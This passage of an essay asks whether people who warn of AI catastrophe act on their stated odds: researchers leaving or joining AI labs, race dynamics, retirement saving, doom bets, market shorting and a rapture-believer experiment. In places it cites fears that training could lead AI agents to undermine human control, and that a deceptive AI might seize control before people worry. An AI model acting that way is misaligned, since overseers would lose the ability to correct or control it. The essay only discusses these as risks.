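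*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff do understand, he wrote, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify continuing.

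The journalist Ian Krietzberg complained to Fortune (2026) that Coxon had exposed no specific wrongdoing. But if Coxon left over a general judgement about where the race was heading, colleagues could know the same facts and judge differently, as some did.

Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before their shares vest, so Coxon gave up all of his by leaving two months early, while the company was preparing to go public. He pointed out that he could no longer gain from a higher valuation. That makes fear marketing an unlikely explanation for his warning, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. His departure is much weaker evidence of how likely he thinks doom is. The reports of his resignation don't include his own estimate, and someone who put doom at 15% but thought it wrong to impose that risk on everybody might leave just as quickly as someone who put it at 95%.

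His job also differed from those of the colleagues who stayed. Pretraining research makes models more capable, so a person who fears those models can hope to reduce the danger a little by quitting, whereas a safety researcher who quits may increase it. One person could therefore be right to leave and another right to stay, even if they had the same fears.

### Hubinger and Marks stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". GDN Online notes that he called the risk from existing models low but was worried about what AI might become if it began improving itself.

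Hubinger had explained his choice of employer more fully in early 2023, when he left MIRI for Anthropic after three years. He said that he wanted to be closer to the most advanced models, which he thought were becoming quite scary, and that the move did not reflect any substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. He accepted that Anthropic's capabilities work did some harm, for example by increasing competition. But he described his risk estimates as pessimistic, and argued that pessimists often have good reason to make bets whose results could vary widely, such as building leading models to do safety research on them and influence other labs.

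A critic who inferred beliefs from jobs would have concluded that Hubinger had cheered up. His own explanation makes sense for a pessimist, as the threshold model from the small-chance reply shows. There the log-odds of survival are (*m* − *T*) / *s*, the gap between the expected and the required quality of research, divided by how unpredictable that quality is. Suppose a bet doubles *s* and leaves *m* alone. The log-odds halve, which has these effects:

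| Chance of survival before the bet | Chance of survival after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |

Unpredictability helps someone who expects to lose and hurts someone who expects to win, so Hubinger's argument is most persuasive for a person who thinks doom is more likely than not. He gave no number in 2023, and "more than 10%" is only a lower bound on extinction within ten years, so his overall estimate could be much higher. The argument also assumes that the bet does not worsen *m* too much. If building leading models brought superintelligence closer and more than doubled the gap between the research humanity has and the research it needs, even the pessimist would be worse off.

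Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer account, speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers carry on despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and because they think they are racing less responsible developers. He said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. The plan, insofar as there is one, is for each generation of AI to become good enough at alignment to align the next one better than people could. Marks works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. A third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

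Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If fear alone drove people out, the most senior would leave first. They might stay because they have the most money at stake, or because they have the most say in what the company does. But this is one employee's impression, and the pattern could also be because many of Anthropic's earliest staff joined because they were already worried about AI, and early staff tend to become senior staff.

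### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve very rapidly, and that present training methods could motivate AI agents to undermine human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were all-things-considered figures that already allowed for his being wrong. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could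 reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required, and said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices.

His figure is at least as alarming as Hubinger's lower bound. At a constant 15% every three years, the risk would reach about 42% over a decade. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rate could easily change and people might survive a loss of control. Still, nobody could have guessed from their positions that the new board member's estimate was this high.

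By November Christiano sounded more worried. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within a year, and he said the risk was more like 10% than 1%. Someone who still thought it was 4% could say that too, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

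He also said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he argued, an adversary could steal a lab's models or methods and race ahead if the lab later slowed down for safety. He was speaking as a private citizen while still on the board.

Coxon and Christiano agree that racing towards self-improving AI is dangerous and that the labs are not handling it acceptably, but they disagree about what a worried person can achieve inside a lab. Coxon expects a company under pressure to skip steps in its oversight process, while Christiano joined a committee responsible for oversight. The two might have chosen differently even if they agreed about everything, because a board member can influence a company in ways that a pretraining researcher four months into the job cannot.

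### Kokotajlo and other moves

Daniel Kokotajlo is closer to near-certainty than any of them. He worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. That June he told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, and by April 2025 he was saying 70% to 80%. He said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He also refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

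Critics can fairly ask why someone so pessimistic spent about two years at OpenAI. He was not training models, and he still had some trust in the company and could hope to influence it. He says he left when he lost that trust, so his opinion of OpenAI explains when he left better than his opinion of AI does. His willingness to lose most of his wealth is also strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company.

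Jan Leike, who had put his p(doom) somewhere between 10% and 90%, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining, as Lichtenberg quotes him, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about OpenAI rather than frontier labs in general, and he then went to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the former grant-maker, also joined Anthropic. In 2025 he gave roughly a 50% chance that things would go well even if humanity stayed as reckless as it was. He hoped the company could develop cheap safety measures for competitors to copy, and try out policies that regulators could later impose on everyone.

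| Person | Stated risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% (2024) | Left OpenAI |
| Holden Karnofsky | About 50%, if humanity stays reckless (2025) | Joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | 15% within three years (September 2026) | Joined OpenAI's board |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Left Google to speak freely (2023) |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade (September 2026) | Stayed at Anthropic |

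The figures refer to different outcomes and periods, so the ranking is only approximate, but the people who left do not all have the highest figures. The ranking also covers only people who explained themselves publicly.

### Whether anyone at a lab states 90%

None of these people puts the chance of doom at 90% or more. The closest is an alignment researcher at a major lab, interviewed anonymously for AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. This researcher gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. If permanent disempowerment counts as doom, the researcher falls just short of 90%.

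The researcher expects competition to eventually replace humans with something alien to them, unless a totalitarian regime freezes society's values in place, and expects AI to speed this up. This pessimism has little to do with whether today's methods work, and alignment research may not prevent the outcome. But the gap between 85% and 25% leaves many futures in which people are no longer in charge but are still alive, and a researcher could reasonably work to make those futures more likely than extinction.

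Paul Crowley, a computer scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI catastrophe above 80%, so his estimate could be 90%. But critics do not yet have a clear example of a near-certain pessimist working at a frontier lab.

### A trap for companies

The Next Web argued that the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but nobody thinks they can prevent it alone, because a company that stops work leaves the lead to whichever competitor is least worried.

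Suppose a careful lab and a less careful rival each decide whether to race or slow down, with these invented chances of doom:

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab races | 20% | 12% |
| Careful lab slows down | 22% | 5% |

If the rival is racing, the careful lab makes doom slightly less likely by racing too. Its managers can believe in a 20% risk, hate it and keep building. At least for a company, then, continuing to build does not show disbelief in the risk.

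But if the lab's managers care only about preventing doom, they should slow down as soon as they can be sure that the rival will, and they should welcome an agreement that outsiders can verify. If coming first is worth as much to them as a 10-point cut in the risk, they would race even if the rival slowed down, because a 12% risk minus 10 points is 2%, which is better, to them, than 5%. So whether a lab supports binding limits on everyone is a better test of its managers' motives than whether it is still building. Marks thinks that both commercial incentives and fear of rivals keep developers going, so real managers may fall between these two cases.

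The trap also depends on the gap between 20% and 22%, which nobody can measure and people at the careful lab have a financial reason to believe in. If every company thinks its rivals are less responsible, most of them are wrong. Christiano's statement suggests that a company has more freedom than the word "trap" implies. He wrote that developers have a lot of power to improve matters on their own, by strengthening safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. He still thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

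Near-certain pessimists can't justify working at a frontier lab by arguing that a careful lab should lead. If a careful lab would fail almost as surely as a careless one, its lead would barely improve the odds.

### Newport's moral objection

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that the existence of less cautious rivals excuses no one. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. If AI companies believe their own warnings, he writes, the only morally valid response is to stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others. He accuses companies that don't believe them of frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

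This is a powerful moral objection, and it does not depend on near-certainty. Axios makes a similar comparison with aircraft. Hardly anyone would tolerate a one in ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, even if people inside a lab use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But Newport is describing what believers *ought* to do, which people often fail to do. One of his readers gave the example of fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and carried on, and we don't conclude from this that they secretly thought their product was safe.

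After Hubinger and Marks spoke up, Newport accused them in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* of declaring that they had no interest in stopping. That is unfair to Marks, who had written that many staff at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run unsupervised for days, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and that the companies could give these up and lose almost no expected revenue.

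If Newport is right about the revenue, greed is a poor explanation for why they don't. He guesses that many people at the labs see themselves as prophets, ushering in a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. This fits badly with the idea that they are only pretending to be afraid, and in effect he is now criticising their beliefs rather than doubting their sincerity.

### Using a lab against itself

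Andrew Critch, who chose to work in healthcare AI himself, defends some of the behaviour that Newport condemns. In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, he imagines a lab that says nobody should be allowed to build AGI without adequate regulation, builds it anyway, and uses its money and prominence to campaign for that regulation. He thinks this "reformative hypocrisy" can do more good than staying out, because the lab diverts resources from a dangerous activity into stopping it.

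Critch contrasts the reformative kind of lab with one that admits the danger but dismisses regulation as hopeless, which weakens the idea that anyone should regulate AI. Worse still is a lab that calls for regulation in public and undermines it in private. Because such a lab can pass for a reformative one for a long time, Critch wants people to watch what labs do and reward only honest efforts at reform.

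By that standard, a lab's warnings don't count in its favor until it acts on them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave up a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February 2026. A company caught in the trap might do that reluctantly, but a company that had never meant to keep the promise might do it too. Hubinger's public admission that his employer has no plan is easier to believe, because it helps people who want to restrain the company, and he made it weeks before the company hoped to sell shares.

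Critch's defence works for almost any probability of doom, as long as the reform is more likely to succeed with the lab's help than without it. In principle, even someone who puts that probability at 99% could work at a lab to get it shut down.

### Whether safety work at labs does harm

Others in the field think worried people at the labs do more harm than good, whatever they intend. Safety research can make models more reliable and so easier to sell. A company can point to its safety team to reassure politicians and attract idealistic recruits, some of whom end up making models more capable. Safety staff may also have so little power that they mainly improve the company's image, and it would do the same things without them.

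Joe Carlsmith answers several such objections in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, although he thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than was typical at the company. He thinks frontier labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and showing how an industry should test for it, and Anthropic seems to him unusually likely to do them. He expects the company to do more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He also argues that a person can do good inside a harmful company, so the company's overall effect doesn't settle whether to work there.

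He concedes that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI, and that he is adding to the problem. He also accepts that his salary, shares and colleagues could distort his views. Before joining, he negotiated the right to publish his own opinions on AI without approval, except on his work for Anthropic. He would treat losing the freedom to write what he wants as a strong reason to leave, and plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to. Another Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, has written down lines that the company must not cross and says they would quit if it crossed even one. Observers can later check whether employees keep commitments like these. If a company crosses a line and the employee stays, that is stronger evidence that the stated concern does not guide the employee's choices than the fact that they work there.

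Whether a person should work at a lab also depends more on how much harm the work does than on her credence in doom. Suppose her work there multiplies humanity's odds of survival by *k*. Whether she puts doom at 20% or 95%, she makes survival more likely if *k* is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Two researchers who both say 20% should therefore make opposite choices if one thinks she restrains the company and the other thinks she helps it race. Views about influence and rivals explain much of the difference between Coxon, who thinks the race will overwhelm good intentions, and Christiano, who thinks a determined company could still do a lot.

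The reasons Christiano gives for joining OpenAI's board are enough to explain the choice, so he could have made it while sincerely believing his 15% estimate. The comparison can't prove that he does believe it, and a critic can object that it takes everyone's stated fears at face value when their sincerity is in dispute.

High-estimate researchers also cannot show directly how a near-certain pessimist would behave. For near-certain pessimists, *k* and the credence are harder to separate, because people usually arrive at 99% by concluding that the labs' methods cannot work, which leaves them little reason to help with those methods. We expect most near-certain pessimists to avoid alignment jobs at frontier labs, and the known ones do.

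## Whether pessimists save and bet as if the world will end

A person can work on a nearly hopeless problem for everyone else's sake, but she pays into a pension mostly for her own benefit. Her savings, loans and bets may therefore be better evidence of what she expects than her career is.

The psychologist Paul Bloom tried this test on a computer science professor who had told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance AI would drive humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom acknowledged that the man's finances were none of his business, but guessed that the professor had seen where the questions were leading and didn't want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

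If the professor had said he was saving as usual, Bloom would have had a strong case, because someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of lasting ten years has hardly any use for a pension. His silence is much weaker evidence, since many people, including some who have stopped saving, dislike discussing their money with someone they have just met.

### Pessimists who have stopped saving

Nate Soares has answered Bloom's question in public. Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in *The Atlantic*, that Soares pays nothing into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. Soares repeated this in an interview with the magazine's chief executive, described in TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026), and Gioino reports that Soares has added nothing for a decade. He therefore stopped in about 2016, long before he had a book to promote,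 so publicity is an unlikely motive. But MIRI's leaders still had hopes for their own research then, so he probably didn't need to be near-certain of doom to stop saving.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recalls an alignment researcher cheerfully telling him, at a London party in the summer of 2022, that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension because they all doubted they would need it. The story is second-hand, the writer calls his memory "so so", and nobody recorded what odds these researchers gave. Still, if it is true, they were managing their money as though they had little hope while doing the work that critics take as a sign of hope. Several other people in the field said in comments on the forum that they save normally.

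*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), translates a report for which Rob Price of *Business Insider* interviewed AI workers who had changed how they lived. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Price that he had less money each year than the year before. A safety researcher whom Price calls Henry thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence within a few years. He gave a third of his income to AI safety groups and planned a home-made shelter against engineered diseases, stocked with three years' food, for under $10,000. The food would be useful only after a catastrophe that some people survived.

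Kokotajlo and Henry are high-estimate researchers, so they show that people can act on these fears at odds well below 90%.

### Rich or dead

We would also expect someone who thinks AI will make everybody rich not to save for retirement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Wong that he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on any retirement savings, if people were still around. Pujol (2026) points out in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite* that Elon Musk told people in January 2026 not to worry about saving for retirement, though his reason was the opposite of Soares's.

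Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make the same point about whole economies. People who expect to die soon want to spend while they can. People who expect to be much richer soon also want to spend now, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later. Both groups save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). The three therefore took low real rates as evidence against transformative AI arriving within ten years, whether it turned out well or badly. But they could not have told from high rates which outcome investors expected.

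Someone who expects AI to transform the world may even save more than usual. In the November 2026 discussion *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), one reader pointed out that people who fear falling into a permanent underclass have no reason to save less. So a person's retirement savings can't show what she expects from AI unless she also explains her saving decisions. Soares does explain his, but critics who distrust his stated odds may distrust his explanation too.

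### Saving for the worlds that survive

Another reader in that discussion argued that a pessimist should save anyway. Someone who thinks she has an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which she would have her whole life ahead of her. This applies the reasoning behind playing to one's outs to personal finance.

The strength of the argument depends on the odds. A 35-year-old who invests $1,000 at 5% a year above inflation will have about $3,390 when she is 60. The second column of the table gives this amount multiplied by her chance of living to spend it. The last column shows how useful a dollar would have to be to her at 60, compared with a dollar today, for saving to be worthwhile.

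| Credence in doom before she is 60 | Expected value of $1,000 saved | How useful a dollar must be at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,710 | 0.4 times as useful |
| 50% | $1,690 | 0.6 times |
| 80% | $680 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | $340 | 3 times |
| 99% | $34 | 30 times |

A researcher who sees an 80% chance that the world will end should probably still save something, because a dollar would be worth a lot more to her in old age, with no other income, than it is now on a good salary. At 90% the decision is closer. At 99% saving is very hard to justify, so if she still puts away a normal share of her salary for its own sake, that is stronger evidence than her job could be that she expects better odds than she states.

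However, they would need to know what kind of account she uses. Some American employers match their employees' contributions. If an employer adds $1,000 to her $1,000 and she later withdraws both, paying a 10% early withdrawal penalty, she has $1,800 before income tax. Even a person who expected to die within ten years would want that, provided the plan let her withdraw the money in time. One forum writer argues that many people overestimate how hard it is to get money out of these accounts. A reader replied that the penalties can be severe for someone whose balance is mostly investment gains, which may be true of anyone who bought AI shares early. Such a person could lose about 47% of the gains to tax and penalties, compared with about 24% in an ordinary account.

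Pausing retirement saving for a few years isn't much of a sacrifice either. A participant in that exchange mentioned a story about analysts at RAND, an American defence think tank, who stopped saving for retirement in the 1940s and 1950s because they thought nuclear war was so likely. The participant doubted that any of them ended up poor. They had good salaries and could start saving again when the war didn't happen. Soares's decade is a larger commitment, but we don't know what other savings he has.

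### People who know they will die soon

Critics such as Bloom assume that someone who truly expects to die will change how she handles money. A forum writer who summarised research on spending before death reported that, after a fatal diagnosis, people spend much more on medical care and moderately change their giving, investing and other spending, but otherwise manage their money much as they did before. If people behave this way after a doctor tells them they are dying, an AI pessimist's ordinary financial habits are weak evidence that she doesn't believe what she says.

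The comparison is imperfect because a person who expects AI to kill everyone has less reason to keep saving than a dying patient, who can leave her money to her children. The rise in medical spending may be the closer parallel. Patients pay for whatever might keep them alive, and the equivalent for an AI pessimist would be giving money to a campaign or a research group.

The same writer thinks that pessimists live normally mainly for social reasons. People who expect a future have a familiar plan to follow: get a good job, buy a house and pay into a pension. A person who doesn't expect one would have to make up her own plan, which would take effort and make her less credible. For example, a campaigner would find it harder to persuade a politician of anything if she told him that she had spent her pension on a bunker and a farewell tour.

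### Bets in which the optimist pays first

Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that unaligned AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, so that Yudkowsky could use the money before the world ended. If it has not ended by the deadline, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface.

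If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and expects to pay $200 multiplied by the chance that the world survives. He comes out ahead if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. But he could also invest the $100. At a real interest rate *r* over *n* years, the bet pays for anyone whose credence in doom by the deadline is above

1 − (1 + *r*)^*n* / 2.

At 5% a year for 13 years, $100 grows to about $189, so Yudkowsky's side of the bet suits anyone who puts the chance of the world ending in that time above about 6%. Caplan called the bet mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. One of his readers, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from any other loan.

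In 2026, Greg Colburn accepted a similar bet for a larger sum. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colburn $250, and that Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there at the start of 2030. Caplan would double his money in less than four years, compared with thirteen in the first bet, so interest helps Colburn much less. The table uses four years for the second bet.

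| Real interest rate | Credence needed for the 2017 bet | Credence needed for the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Any | 27% |

Accepting Colburn's bet is therefore better evidence that someone expects doom soon. Accepting either bet doesn't show that someone is nearly certain of doom, because a person who thinks doom by 2030 is 60% likely would accept both. A person who is 99% sure of doom but expects it in the 2040s should turn down the 2026 bet.

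Yudkowsky also proposed the bet as a humorous way to exploit Caplan's luck, as he explained in a comment under Caplan's post. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". It is a counterexample to critics' claim that pessimists never bet on doom, but it doesn't prove how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is.

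A less famous bet would reveal more. Another commenter on the same post said that he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of this is below 1%. Someone who was sure that unaligned superintelligence was coming, but thought it had only a 90% chance of killing everyone, would expect to pay $100 on average in return for the $10. Accepting these odds fits Yudkowsky's near-certainty that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. However, $10 is so little that he might have accepted for fun.

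One of Caplan's readers wondered why pessimists don't bet far more. One reason is that the optimist has to trust someone who expects never to repay him and may have spent the money by 2030. Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously.

Ordinary loans are less attractive to a pessimist than Caplan suggests. Repayments usually start the next month, so someone who expects doom in ten years would expect to repay a five-year loan in full. A thirty-year mortgage would suit her better. She could also borrow to fund a campaign for a ban, since she would gladly repay the debt in any world where the campaign had worked. Even a pessimist with no interest in luxuries therefore has a reason to borrow, which makes Caplan's question harder to dismiss. She might answer that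 she would lose her influence if she went bankrupt, but that is only a reason to borrow cautiously.

A third bet of Caplan's avoids the problem of telling good outcomes from bad ones. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the change is large enough by the end of 2044. The bet tests whether he believes in powerful AI, but not how likely he thinks doom is.

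### Cowen's challenge to short the market

In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Tyler Cowen suggested that pessimists instead "short" some markets (bet that prices will fall) or buy investments that gain when prices swing sharply. They could then use the profits to relieve suffering in Somalia for a few years before the world ends. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he says he has never met an effective altruist who understands finance as well as they understand subjects like bed nets or asteroid risk.

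Cowen made the proposal more specific in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He advises worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their money in shares. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The options he recommends set that price far below today's, so they are cheap and usually expire worthless, but they pay many times their cost in a crash. He thinks few if any worried people buy them, perhaps because, deep down, they realise that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

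Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers argued that betting against the market would be a terrible idea if AI brings a boom and pointless if it kills everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, agrees that people who fear AI and people who think it will go well look alike to an investor. People worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, including Nvidia shares and options that pay off if the market soars. In his view, the opposite of their position is that AI is a bubble, not that AI will go well.

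Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which prices fall and people can still collect their winnings. Some pessimists told him there would be no such period, because a deceptive AI would control everything before anyone started to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he points out that the person making this argument is already worried. He asks why other investors would never be persuaded if the evidence keeps growing, and why the pessimist is so sure today if no future evidence could persuade those investors.

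This is a good objection to anyone who says that nobody will foresee doom, but widespread alarm doesn't have to lower share prices. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to go public when its own researchers gave their warnings in September 2026. Investors can believe a warning and still want to own the company until the last moment, especially if they expect enormous profits before then.

Whether a pessimist should buy puts depends on how she expects events to unfold. If they pay 50 times their cost in a crash, $5,000 of puts is worth buying when the chance of a crash that year is above 2%, counting only crashes that would leave her able to collect and use the money. Someone who is 99% sure of doom but expects a boom followed by a sudden end might put that chance at 0.5%, so she should not buy them. Someone who puts doom at 10% but expects several frightening accidents might say 5%, so she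 should. Cowen therefore can't conclude from a refusal to buy puts that somebody secretly expects AI to go well.

Timing is also a problem. Cowen says that an investor who is unsure when trouble will come can keep buying short-dated options, but she pays again every time they expire. One forum writer found that a fund that gains when investors expect larger price swings had lost 90% of its value in about five years. Even the panic at the start of the Covid pandemic only returned it to its 2017 level.

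Cowen's idea works best for pessimists who think a ban could save humanity. If governments halted AI development, shares in AI companies would presumably fall sharply, and a pessimist who had bet against them would be alive to collect. Another forum writer suggests betting that governments will pass protective laws, since money is worth more to a pessimist if they do. Readers objected that a campaigner needs the money before a law passes. She may reasonably prefer giving $5,000 to the campaign today to having $250,000 after it succeeds.

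### A doomsday with a date

Economists have run a cleaner test on a different group who expected the world to end. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth for five months before destroying it. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered some of his followers a choice between money paid before that date and money paid after it.

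The researchers recruited 27 people outside Camping's Bible study meetings on 8 and 15 May, and kept 23 for the analysis. For comparison, they recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but think nobody can know the date. Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather receive in four weeks than $5 immediately. Coin tosses then decided whether the choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball from a bag. People who had circled the amount on it received a cheque they could cash four weeks later, and the others received $5 immediately. Since nobody could influence the draw, people did best by answering honestly.

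The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7 rather than take $5 now. All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to $500 after the Rapture, and the exception wanted at least $200 to wait. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, $500 in four weeks was worth about $357 to them as long as the world continued. Choosing $5 instead implies that they gave the world at most a 5/357, or 1.4%, chance of continuing. That puts their confidence in the prophecy at 98.6% or more, which matches the certainty most of them stated.

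The sample was small, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. The stakes were also low. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some people and a 6% chance for others, so refusing to wait cost a follower about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. A believer might give up that much just to avoid feeling disloyal. But the choices were private, and people in the two groups answered alike. Several participants also said they were making larger financial decisions because of the prophecy.

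So people who sincerely expect the world to end can act on that belief with their own money. A financial test can show that they are sincere, but they may still ignore evidence. When 21 May passed, Camping's followers on an online forum proposed one new date after another, usually within a day, until he announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place.

The fixed date made the test possible. Every follower agreed that money would be useless after 21 May, whether they went to heaven or stayed behind, so the researchers could use state-dependent utility to their advantage. The followers also had no hope of preventing the event, and nobody was promising them riches if it didn't happen.

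The same offer would reveal almost nothing about an AI pessimist. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of doom within ten years, with a constant risk over that time, the chance of it in the next four weeks is about 0.5%. She would want roughly three cents extra to make up for that risk, far less than the $2 that the median Adventist wanted just for waiting.

Researchers would have to offer her money in 2035 or 2045 instead. They would also need to make the same offer to people who expect AI to change little and to people who expect it to make everyone rich. If near-certain pessimists demanded much more for waiting than both groups did, that would be good evidence that they believe the odds they state. If they answered like people who expect little change, critics would have the evidence of more hopeful expectations that they have so far looked for in pessimists' careers.
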